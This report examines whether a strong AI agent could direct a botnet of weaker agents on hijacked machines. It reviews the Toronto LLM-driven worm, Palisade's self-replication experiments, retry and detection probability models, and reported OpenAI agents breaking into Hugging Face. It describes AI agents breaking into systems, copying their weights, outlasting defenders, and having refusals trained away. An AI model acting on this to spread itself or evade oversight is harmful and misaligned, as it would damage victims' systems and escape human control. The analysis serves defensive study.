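# Can a capable AI agent run a botnet of weaker AI agents, and how serious is the threat?

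## What exactly is being claimed?

An AI-run botnet is a threat scenario in computer security and AI safety in which a capable AI agent directs many weaker agents running on computers whose owners never agreed to host them. The operation continues while defenders try to stop it. The claim is that a combination of merely good systems would be enough for this, whereas older arguments about losing control of AI mostly depend on superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly everything.

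### Botnets, worms and agents

A botnet is a set of compromised machines that someone controls together without their owners' consent. A standard example is Mirai, from 2016, which consisted of some 300,000 webcams, routers and video recorders, according to CRN's *Three Men Plead Guilty To The Massive Mirai IoT Botnet 2016 Attack*. The devices made no decisions of their own. They received their targets from the attackers' servers, as the Center for Internet Security's *The Mirai Botnet* explains, and then flooded those targets with traffic. A botnet's command and control consists of such servers and the channel that carries their instructions. The FBI recorded at least two waves of flooding on 21 October 2016 against a company that managed internet addresses for more than 80 websites, and believed the devices responsible were infected with a variant of Mirai.

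Mirai was also a worm, which is malware that copies itself from one machine to another without human help. CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, a US government alert, describes botnets of this type as networks of devices carrying self-propagating malware. But someone can also build a botnet by hand, and a worm can spread without anyone controlling it. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms of 2017, were a few hundred kilobytes each and did more than $14 billion of damage with no adaptive logic. Malware can therefore do great harm without intelligence, so the question is what intelligence would add.

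An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes the loop in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026). A program sends the model a prompt asking what to do next, carries out the action the model proposes, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. The software around the model, which gives it tools, memory and instructions, is called the harness. On a long task the prompt gets cluttered, so the program can start a second loop with a clean prompt for one piece of the work and take back only the result. The agent that plans the work and hands out the pieces is called the orchestrator, and an agent that does a piece is called a sub-agent. The two can use different models and run on different machines, and the botnet scenario depends on this.

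It also depends on where the model runs. Most people use the strongest models through a provider's service, and the provider can close their accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download. A local model runs on hardware its user controls, legitimately or not. The software developer Houston (2026) writes in *Ant Colonies in the Machine* that when a model has open weights and runs locally, the provider can no longer shut it off.

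### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Weak models can do useful offensive work. With a suitable harness, a model small enough for modest hardware can carry out real parts of a break-in.
2. A stronger model can plan for the weak ones and correct them when they go wrong.
3. Compromised machines can supply the computing power that the models need.
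4. The whole can outlast attempts to remove it.
5. Therefore a lasting cyber operation run by AI does not require superintelligence.

Each premise corresponds to an element to look for in a real case or an experiment: sub-agents that can reason, a strong orchestrator, stolen hardware to run the sub-agents on, and survival against active defenders. A case with only one or two of these elements is evidence for only the matching premises. A case would need all four to be an example of a capable AI agent running a botnet of weaker ones.

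The conclusion is only that an operation can keep going, and it might do so for years while doing little harm. The premises also partly depend on one another. Larger models make premise 1 easier to satisfy but premise 3 harder, since few hijacked machines could run one. If the orchestrator is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, it normally runs on its provider's computers and the provider can cut it off. If it is a large open-weight model on hijacked hardware, the operation needs machines far more powerful than a webcam, and their owners are more likely to notice. Either way, premise 4 has to hold for the orchestrator as well as for the sub-agents.

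Why should it matter that the sub-agents reason? Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, offers a simple model. Ordinary botnets and worms repeat one attack, so against a given target a million attempts typically all succeed or all fail. Agents that each try something different would turn the million attempts into a million separate chances. Lohn writes the probability that at least one attempt gets through as

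L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where n is the number of defences in the way, p is the chance that any one of them fails, and N is the number of independent attempts. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attempts have about one chance in a thousand of producing a breach. By the same formula, about 27 such defences would hold five million attempts to the same odds. Lohn takes this as encouraging, because defences need to grow only steadily while attacks multiply. It is more encouraging for a bank than for a small business, which is unlikely to have 27 independent layers of anything.

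If an attacker remembers how it got past each defence, the expected number of failed attempts before it has beaten all n defences is n(1 − p)/p, which rises only in proportion to n. Protection then comes mostly from the chance of detecting the attacker before it gets through. In Lohn's example, 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection at every attempt, keep the risk of a breach from 100,000 separate attackers below 5%. Lohn leaves out attackers who share what they learn, reasoning that they would fear defenders listening in. But an orchestrator that gathers the failures of all its sub-agents would do that sharing by default. If premise 2 is true, this sharing is probably where it matters most.

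### Who does the thinking, and who sets the goal

People use the phrase "AI botnet" for arrangements that have little in common. In an AI-operated botnet, the infected machines run ordinary malware, as the webcams in the Mirai botnet did, but an AI issues the commands that a human operator used to issue. Trend Micro, a security company, documented a case in which a Russian speaker told an AI agent in everyday language what he wanted from the infected machines, and the agent issued the commands. The botnet had eight machines, at a dental clinic, according to TechRadar's *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*.

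In an orchestrated botnet, the compromised machines run their own models. Each sub-agent receives a task, works out how to do it under local conditions, and reports back to a stronger agent. The numbered argument describes this arrangement, which is the hardest to build.

A leaderless swarm has no orchestrator. Many agents work at once and coordinate through the traces they leave for one another. Houston compares this to an ant colony and argues that frontier models are unnecessary, because large numbers of persistent agents can make up for a lack of intelligence. Defenders have no central agent to find and remove. But nothing corrects a weak model that is going wrong, so the swarm depends much more on premise 1.

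Observers can easily mistake a swarm of agents for an orchestrated group. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally left messages for one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport first explained the "swarm" as the usual arrangement, in which a main loop hands work to secondary loops. On 1 September he corrected this, writing that OpenAI had apparently been running many hundreds of independent loops with little or no orchestration among them. Those loops ran on OpenAI's own servers, so this case lacks a botnet's stolen hardware.

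Worms made of malicious text are different because they don't bring their own model to the machines they reach. They spread from one legitimate AI assistant to another inside messages or documents.

The goal of such an operation could come from people or from an AI. In Dubber and Lazar's illustration, a state gives its system a one-line instruction to disrupt another country's elections, and the software plans everything else. An AI could also start the operation without being told to, perhaps as a way to complete some harmless-sounding task. The machinery could be identical in both cases. Evidence that agents can run such an operation therefore helps us judge what a criminal or a government could do with them, but is of very little help in judging whether an AI would start one unprompted.

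### Where the idea came from

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, now the independent organisation METR, ran the first serious tests of whether language-model agents could survive by themselves. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues defined "autonomous replication and adaptation" by four abilities: making money, turning money or other resources into computing power, installing and improving itself on new systems, and recognising a failing strategy and switching to another. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, all of which they thought easier than autonomous replication itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of replicating in the wild.

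Three of those agents could already delegate to sub-agents, but one run showed how poorly this worked at the time. The agent was told to obtain the login details of a particular Harvard student, who had agreed to take part. It delegated the background research without mentioning Harvard, and the research it got back was about someone else with the same name. The models of 2023 are long obsolete, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The definition is less dated, but it describes a different threat from the orchestrated botnet. An agent that meets it might rent its computers with money it has earned, and its copies would be as capable as it is.

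*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, June 2023), a piece of fiction, came closer on two points. In the story, a small group of open-source developers releases an agent whose goal is to raise its benchmark scores. It copies itself, despite a routine meant to prevent that, because copies working in parallel improve the scores. The developers switch off their server, but results keep arriving from elsewhere. Programs that detect and delete the copies work for a while, but the copies that escape deletion go on to multiply. By the time the large AI companies shut off access to their models, some agents have begun copying medium-sized models onto other servers. The agents are good at hacking and at manipulating people, though none of them is yet a true artificial general intelligence.

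The story includes hardware taken without permission and survival against defenders, but for most of it there is no orchestrator. The copies mostly fight one another, and order returns only when one of them dominates and continues to improve itself. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in a comment that the open-source models of the day were not smart enough to start such an ecosystem, and that the best systems would always be in the big laboratories. Von Wendt agreed that the scenario was not the most likely one. Open-weight models have since improved, which weakens Kokotajlo's first point, but his second still matters for premise 2 because it bears on who controls the best orchestrators.

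Other parts of the idea appeared in separate works. In the vignette *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a model tries to break into machines with graphics processors, the chips AI models usually run on, so that it can run more copies of itself. METR published an analysis of rogue replication in 2024. The survey *Large Model Based Agents* (2024) listed "intelligent botnets", which use language models to study a target's weaknesses and refine their attacks, among the dangers to networks of AI agents. It doesn't specify whether the language models run centrally or on the compromised machines.

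The earliest clear statement of something close to the full scenario appears to be a June 2025 paper by Dubber and Lazar. They describe a fully autonomous military cyber weapon in which an "operations module" directs specialised modules for tasks such as research, networking and writing code. The weapon would copy itself across many networks and replace the parts that defenders remove. Dubber and Lazar state that none of this requires superintelligence, and they expect the problem to arrive long before superintelligent agents do.

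They acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a weapon, and they described a reliable operations module as technically possible but not yet a reality. To the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work without supervision, they replied that computer networks are far easier to interpret than a battlefield, and that even WannaCry and NotPetya spread worldwide. This reply is only half convincing. Those worms show that crude code can spread, which nobody doubted, but not that a planning agent can sustain a long operation while people are trying to deceive it.

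Dubber and Lazar's account also differs from the scenario in this report because the specialised modules need not be weaker than the one that directs them. To spread the system out, they rely largely on splitting a model into parts that run on different machines. They concede that slow and unreliable connections would make this hard, but treat it as an engineering problem that might take a few years to solve. A botnet of weaker agents would avoid much of the difficulty, because each machine would run a whole small model and would need to exchange only tasks and results.

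Work on that missing piece soon followed. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 432* that the security company Dreadnode had built prototype malware that used a language model already on the victim's computer and needed no command-and-control server. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that runs open-weight models on the machines it compromises. Each copy acts as an independent agent, with no stronger model directing it.

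## How does an agent that tries, fails and adapts differ from earlier malware?

Computer worms broke into machines and copied themselves decades before language models existed, and some were already programmed to choose between several methods of attack. Three famous worms show how much a program can do when its author has made all the choices beforehand.

### Worms with their choices written in advance

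On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that spread to thousands of machines. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how it got into them. The worm exploited flaws in two common programs, one that looked up information about users and one that delivered mail. It guessed passwords from lists of common words, and some sites reported that this broke more than half of their passwords. It also looked for machines that accepted logins from the infected machine without a password.

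Everything the worm could do was in the program from the start. One of its attacks worked on VAX computers but only crashed the targeted program on Sun machines, because Morris had not included the code for them, which Spafford says would have taken a matter of hours to write. The worm could not work out why the attack had failed, let alone write the missing code. By five the next morning, researchers at Berkeley had published interim measures against it, including a preliminary patch (a software update that fixes a flaw) for the mail program. By nine that evening, they had posted patches for all the software flaws it used.

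WannaCry, in May 2017, was simpler. It relied on EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a particular flaw) that the US National Security Agency had developed for Windows. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many companies had not applied it, according to IBM's *Petya weren't expecting this*. The worm infected more than 300,000 computers in a few days, but it couldn't use that exploit against a patched machine.

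CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) records that NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017 and that the US government later attributed it to the Russian military. NotPetya first tried EternalBlue and a related exploit. If a machine was patched against them, it used login details collected from the computer it had already infected, with ordinary Windows administration tools, to get into other machines on the network, according to an advisory from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. Guan and colleagues write that patching the finite set of flaws a worm exploits has so far been enough to interrupt its spread. That fits WannaCry well, but NotPetya could also reach patched machines.

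Criminals have also changed their malware after releasing it. Emotet, which researchers first detected in 2014, began as a program for stealing banking passwords. In 2016 and 2017 its operators turned it into a "loader", which let them install other software of their choice on infected machines. Police in several countries disrupted its servers in 2021, but it came back with new capabilities. An operation like this also tries, fails and adapts, but it relies on people to do the adapting, and they can't study every infected machine separately.

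### The loop, and who writes the attack

An agent brings some of that adapting into the malware. It checks what software a machine is running, guesses what might be weak, and acts on that guess. If the attempt fails, it reads the error and decides whether the idea was wrong or only the execution. Then it revises one or the other and tries again. Human intruders have always used much the same try-fail-adapt loop.

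Guan and colleagues describe the difference as encoded versus generated logic. With encoded logic, the malware's author writes the attack steps beforehand, and they stop working when the target differs from what the author assumed. With generated logic, a language model writes the steps during the attack, based on what it finds on the target.

When a method fails, an agent can sometimes find an alternative that nobody wrote in advance. The Morris worm went through its methods in order, and NotPetya switched methods when the first ones failed, but their programmers had foreseen those failures and written the alternatives. In one of the Toronto experiments, the worm had got into a machine but could not download the software it needed to run there because of a security certificate error. The agent worked out that the machine did not trust the certificate, switched to unencrypted downloads and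 carried on. The researchers had caused the error by an oversight, and the agent's instructions contained no guidance on certificates.

A small model needs help to do all of this. Guan and colleagues found that models of the size they used tend to repeat failed attacks and lose track of passwords they have found. The harness kept the records and forced the agent to abandon approaches that weren't working. It also provided ready-made tools for routine tasks, because the model couldn't reliably write the code for them. So some of this worm's logic was still written in advance, and the model filled in the parts that vary from one machine to the next.

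### What a patch still does

A worm whose encoded logic contains three exploits is harmless to any machine that has the three matching patches, and the same patches work for everyone. An agent that generates its logic can look for another way in when a patch closes one. Defenders then have to find whatever is weak on each machine. Some of these weaknesses, such as a reused password or a service that an administrator left open to the whole network, have no patch because they aren't flaws in a product.

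An agent can also exploit new flaws sooner. To add an exploit to an ordinary worm, its author has to write a new version and get it to the infected machines. Guan and colleagues tested their worm on three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. It could exploit all three by reading public information about them during the attack. For two of them, a single document of published instructions was enough. This makes the days between a flaw's announcement and the installation of its patch more dangerous.

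Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity, went further in Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, arguing that a worm that reasons will find another hole whenever someone patches one. This holds only while another hole exists, and every machine in the Toronto test network had at least one by design. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, lists patching among the measures that still break the worm's paths, along with dividing up the network, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen login details. Patching still helps, but fixing one well-known flaw on every machine no longer ends an outbreak.

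### Would a script do as well?

If the agent only uses known attacks, an attacker could instead write a script that tries every published exploit against every machine. The script would be fast and cheap to run, and it would not need a graphics processor.

Guan and colleagues answer that a script, however large its library, follows checks and branches that its author set beforehand. It can't interpret ambiguous evidence or put together a new sequence of steps based on what it finds. This limit matters most for weaknesses that differ from one system to the next, such as badly set permissions or a logic error in a company's own web application. To exploit one of these, an attacker has to explore, connect several clues and decide which is worth following.

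Their results give this answer some support. The worm succeeded about as often on weaknesses of this kind, which had no ready-made exploit, as on known flaws. It also did about as well without a standard library of exploits as with one. However, they do not report testing a scripted attacker on the same network, which is the comparison needed to answer the objection. At least eleven of the flaws they planted come from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers already exploit, and some had public exploit code. A good script might well have taken over many of those machines faster than the worm did.

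*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an older experiment in which an agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while vulnerability scanners exploited none. The agent had descriptions of the flaws, and without them its success rate fell to 7% (Erdem, 2026, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*). GPT-4 is long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the results show that the agent's advantage came from turning written descriptions into working attacks, which the scanners could not do.

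Two sceptics quoted by Live Science describe a similar advantage. Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, said the intelligence lies in how quickly an attacker can choose and sequence attacks on known vulnerabilities, not in discovering new ones. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, said the model interprets what the software finds, suggests what to try next and adjusts when something fails. He called the worm "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment".

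There is little disagreement about the mechanism. Guan and colleagues don't claim that their worm discovers new kinds of flaw, and they argue that most real attacks don't need one. Skilled intruders also spend much of their time choosing and sequencing known attacks, so automating that work would matter even if the model never invented anything. Agee's criticism of the environment is more serious, because it bears on how often the loop would succeed on an ordinary company's network, where many machines have no easy weakness and someone may be watching.

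### Tailored attacks and attacks that scale

Attackers have long had to choose between putting effort into each victim and reaching many people. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of cybercrime, separates scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many victims there are, from targeted attacks, which take work on each one. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people, so must pick victims worth much more than the average. Few people qualify. Fewer than 2% of Americans, for instance, have above-average wealth. The paper uses this to explain why so many careless people come to no harm.

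Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express the attacker's side as a simple sum:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Attacking a program with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so criminals concentrate on popular software. They also do the same thing to every victim, such as encrypting all the files and demanding a ransom. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models lower the cost of tailoring attacks, so an attacker could afford to look for flaws in obscure software and work out what is valuable on each machine.

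They tested part of this on half a million emails from the collapsed energy company Enron. A conventional tool for spotting sensitive data found slightly more than 300 passwords, and nearly a third of what it flagged was wrong. A language model found over 600, with fewer than 5% of its answers wrong, but it cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool.

Guan and colleagues say that a worm like theirs removes the trade-off, because it tailors each attack and runs on stolen computers at no extra cost to the attacker. The saving in money is plausible, but generating tailored attacks has so far been slow. The worm made hundreds of calls to the model for every target and needed about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, although every machine on it was vulnerable. WannaCry infected 300,000 computers in about the same time. Faster models and hardware will narrow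 this gap.

### When does trying again pay?

Carlini and colleagues also argue that unreliability matters less to criminals than to most users of AI. If a tenth of attempted attacks fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about a tenth of the proceeds. An agent that can try again loses even less. If a whole machine counts as one defence, Lohn's formula shrinks to the chance P that at least one of n independent tries succeeds, where p is the chance for each try:

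P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, an agent that tries up to five times on each machine would get into about 92% of machines (1 − 0.6⁵), even though any single attempt would probably fail.

Suppose instead that each try succeeds with probability 0.8 on half the machines and never succeeds on the other half. The average success rate on a single try is still 0.4, but five tries now take over almost all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the machines. Even five hundred tries would add almost nothing. Real networks probably lie between these two cases, with success rates spread over a range. The table compares all three cases at the same average rate.

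| Success rate on each machine | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 on every machine | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 | 40% | 79% | 94% |
| 0.8 on half, 0 on the other half | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the middle pattern on other tasks, in language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and in repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful requests. On any single problem or request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, as the formula predicts. The average across all of them shrinks much more slowly, because a few on which success is nearly impossible keep the average high. If the density of success rates p close to zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, the average failure rate after a large number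 of tries, n, falls in proportion to n⁻ᵇ. For rates spread evenly from zero, b is 1, so ten times as many tries leave about a tenth as many failures.

Erdem ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately weak machine, with the same instructions every time. Depending on the model, between 25 and 85 of the 100 runs broke into all three of the machine's services. Because the target never changed, chance in the models' behaviour must account for much of the variation between runs of the same model. The weakest model was the only one running on local hardware, and its most common fault was declaring the job finished too early, which it did in 52 runs. Trying again can correct that kind of mistake. With a 25% chance of success per try, five independent tries would give a 76% chance of at least one success. These are old models, and the harness prodded them whenever they stalled, so the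 exact figures matter less than the finding that identical attempts had different results.

Retrying helps less when some machines are much harder to break into than others. In the Toronto experiments, success rates per try ranged from 100% on the easiest machine to about 2% on the hardest. Putting the rates for all 33 machines into the formula gives about 83% success after five tries, compared with 96% if every machine had had the average rate. Retrying did help this worm. In two-thirds of its failed break-ins, the agent had the right idea but wrote faulty code, and further tries can help with that kind of failure. But at the hardest machine's 2% per try, an agent needs about 34 tries for an even chance of getting in. If a defender has a 5% chance of noticing each try, the figure Lohn uses as an illustration, the chance of detection by then is over 80%.

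The formula also ignores some reasons why attempts may not be independent. Some attempts in Toronto failed because the target had stopped responding properly, probably because of earlier attacks, so trying again was of little use. Other machines needed a password stored elsewhere on the network, and every attempt by that route would fail until a copy of the worm found it.

The password case shows why an attacker gains more by adapting than by repeating. In Lohn's example, an attacker faces ten defences that each fail 43% of the time. An attacker who starts afresh at every attempt needs about 4,600 attempts on average, while one who remembers how to beat each defence can expect only about 13 failures. In Lohn's model, defenders also repair everything once they detect an intruder, which sends even the attacker who remembers back to the beginning.

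Persistence helps when failures come from bad luck or from a missing fact that someone can still find, but it does little when the model lacks the necessary ability. Copies of one small model share the same weaknesses, so adding more of them will not help with a kind of system that none can handle unless they also get help from a more knowledgeable source.

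## Can small open models break into machines and copy themselves?

In April 2025 the best available answer was no, even for the largest models. *RepliBench*, a benchmark of 86 tasks in 20 groups from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divided self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, getting the money or computing power to run a copy, installing the copy on a new system, and keeping it running there for a long time without people regaining control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five frontier models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. According to *RepliBench*, none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

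The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed financial services' identity checks for new customers and struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Because AISI tested these abilities separately, a model that can do every necessary task may still fail to combine them. Failure is stronger evidence, since a model that can't do one of the necessary tasks probably can't replicate.

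AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 groups, while two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The models were still weakest at installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Two experiments in the spring of 2026 made the 2025 finding outdated. Models had improved, and the agents also broke into machines instead of renting them, so they needed no money and faced no identity checks. Neither experiment tested whether agents could keep a copy running when people want it removed, which was the other weakness AISI had found.

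### The Toronto worm

In the larger experiment, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto built a worm that uses an open-weight model from 2025. They have not named the model, to avoid helping attackers, but it fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. They gave it no extra training. The model was "quantized", which means that its weights are stored less precisely so that they take up less memory.

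The team tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. The machines ran either Linux or Windows, and the team had planted at least one weakness on each, either a publicly catalogued software flaw or a more general mistake such as a default password. In each of 15 runs, they released the worm from a single attacking machine and left it alone for seven days. The worm rewrote its own code after a failure several times, so the team could not rely on its logs. They instead used separate programs to check whether it controlled each machine and whether a copy was running there.

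| Stage | Average per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the weakness | 31.3 vulnerabilities | 82% of attempts |
| Gaining administrator control | 23.1 machines | 44% of attempts |
| Starting a working copy | 20.4 machines | 88% of the machines it had taken over |

Fewer than half of the worm's attempts succeeded, but it still took control of 70% of the machines because new copies kept attacking machines that had resisted earlier copies. The copies also made working copies of their own. The average run reached about five generations, counting from the attacking machine, and two of the 15 runs reached a seventh.

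Most of the failures came from poor execution. When the worm failed to identify a weakness, it had usually hallucinated one or spent its time on a harmless service. Faulty code accounted for 66% of the failed break-ins. In another 25%, the worm identified the kind of weakness the machine had but couldn't find the component that contained it. Everything else, including bad plans, accounted for less than a tenth.

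The model was also much better at some kinds of attack than others. Averaged over machines, it succeeded in 72% of attempts to turn ordinary access into administrator control and 63% of attacks on network services. Its success rates were between 34% and 49% on web applications, Windows and machines that needed a stolen password. Guan and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because public hacking exercises mostly involve Linux and well-known protocols. A company that runs mainly on Windows might therefore have been a harder target for this model.

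On three extra machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Two of the flaws let someone with ordinary access to a Linux machine become its administrator, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those. The third was in Marimo, a program for writing and running code in a browser, and let an attacker run code remotely. The worm exploited it in 13 of 27 attempts.

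The 88% copying rate measures the model together with its ready-made tools for installing the worm's software. The model stepped in when those tools failed on an unusual machine. A criminal could write such tools too, so relying on them hardly reduces the threat.

### Figures that are easy to misread

Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, wrote in Fortune that the worm exploited nearly three-quarters of a simulated corporate network. This follows the paper's figure of 73.8%, which is slightly too high, because 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified, gives 73.8%. The paper's figure for copying, 61.8%, is a share of all 33 machines, so the two percentages shouldn't be compared directly.

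The average result was 20.4 machines out of 33. Some accounts give it as 27, a number from a diagram of one run that Guan and colleagues chose as an illustration.

More importantly, the model ran on the team's own GPUs in the main runs, not on the machines the worm captured. The team had 30 GPUs and wanted to simulate several networks at once, so every agent sent its queries to a shared pool. Five machines in each network stood in for GPU servers. When the worm captured one of these, it started additional agents, but they also used the shared pool. The main runs therefore measure how well the worm could break in and spread its software when its supply of computing power was guaranteed.

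The team tested the missing step separately, on machines with real GPUs attached. The worm copied itself, set up the model and started a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 82%. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool doesn't inflate the number of machines infected, because an agent that fails to set up a new model can keep using an earlier one. They accept that the pool may make the worm seem to spread faster than it would have without it. Their argument assumes that an earlier model is still running, which was safe to assume on a network where nobody was switching anything off.

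The title of the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device* could mislead readers in another way. The worm can attack a camera or a printer, but it can't run its model on one. An agent on such a device forwards its queries to a machine that has a GPU, so the device gives the worm another place to attack from but doesn't add to its capacity to reason. Tom Vazdar's statement to Live Science that a camera becomes "a thinking node in the attack network" is therefore inaccurate. Bob Hutchins objected to the "any device" claim on different grounds, calling it "technically correct and emotionally misleading". He said that any connected device with vulnerable software is in principle open to attack, and that this has been true of malicious code for decades.

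### A network without defenders

No machine on the Toronto network ran antivirus software, an active firewall or endpoint detection (software that watches a computer for suspicious behaviour). The network was flat, so every machine could reach every other. Each machine also had a deliberate weakness, so the worm never had to search through many secure machines to find a few vulnerable ones.

The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. Monitoring software could detect its regular traffic patterns and its reuse of passwords across machines. Michael Agee said that "even a basic monitoring setup could flag some of that behavior". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation.

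Guan and colleagues reply that these limits apply to their prototype and not to this kind of threat, since someone else could use the same reasoning abilities to avoid detection. That is possible, but their experiments give no evidence of how well it would work. A worm that needs many attempts per machine, most of which fail because of broken code, creates a lot of suspicious activity to hide. Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, said in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy". He said the strange things they do can set off defences, but he also expected them to improve.

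Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, told the same reporters that defending against such a worm would take "a perfectly secure system". But on his own laboratory's website, Guan and colleagues write that even basic division of the network into separate segments would substantially limit the worm's reach. The website's account is more believable, because the worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of the machines on a network with no security at all. Defenders evidently don't need perfection to stop it on a given machine.

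The experiment still showed that small open models can drive a worm. Many specialists had thought them too weak, and several earlier evaluations had dismissed them for that reason. David Lie, a Toronto professor who reviewed the paper but did not work on the worm, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns*. He said defenders can use the same kind of AI to find and fix the weaknesses first.

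### Carrying the whole model along

A month before the Toronto paper, the security research lab Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the step that the main Toronto runs had left out. The agent had to break into a server, transfer a full set of model weights to it and get the model running there. A run counted as a success if the new model answered a query.

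The targets were four web applications the researchers wrote for the experiment. Each contained one simple flaw from a common class: hash bypass, template injection, SQL injection or broken access control. In the two injection classes, the application treats an attacker's input as instructions. The agent did not know which flaw it was looking for.

The open models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and the number in each name is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. These models copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 have closed weights that an agent can't access, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows the results against the first target.

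| Model attacking | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
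| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |

The headline percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Some models refused often, including Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of 124 runs. Anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away, so for open models the headline percentages are a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve than the lower figures that include refused runs. With a closed model, a refusal is a real obstacle, and the provider can also close the attacker's account.

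Air and colleagues give a range of 6% to 19% for Qwen3.5-122B, which covers its success rates against three successive targets. The model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target. Copies from earlier runs succeeded in 9% of runs against the second, and copies from that stage succeeded in 6% against the third. The targets had different flaws, so part of the decline may come from the targets and not from any deterioration in the copies.

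They also describe Qwen3.6-27B as matching GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%. The comparison favors the smaller model, because GPT-5.4 had to install a model with about 119 gigabytes of weights, which needs two large GPUs, while Qwen3.6-27B had to install only itself, on one. The two also worked in different software. With 48 runs, a 33% result is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 47%.

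### Breaking in or moving in

The success rate of Anthropic's models on this test rose from 6% for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Nearly all the measured improvement was in transferring and running a large model on an unfamiliar machine. Opus 4 gained administrator control in all 36 of its runs but got a copy of Qwen working in only 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and got the copy working in 29. The target was too easy to break into for the test to measure any improvement in that skill.

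The open models had trouble with installation as well. Qwen3.5-122B gained administrator control in 30 runs and produced a working copy in nine. In 15 of the 30, the agent never started the sub-agent meant to do the copying. Qwen3.6-27B almost always started the sub-agent and transferred the weights in 27 of 28 runs, but got the model to start in only 16. Air and colleagues attribute most failures at this stage to transfers that timed out or agents that ran out of context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and say that these are not limits of capability. That's debatable, since a large part of an agent's work is keeping long jobs within its context.

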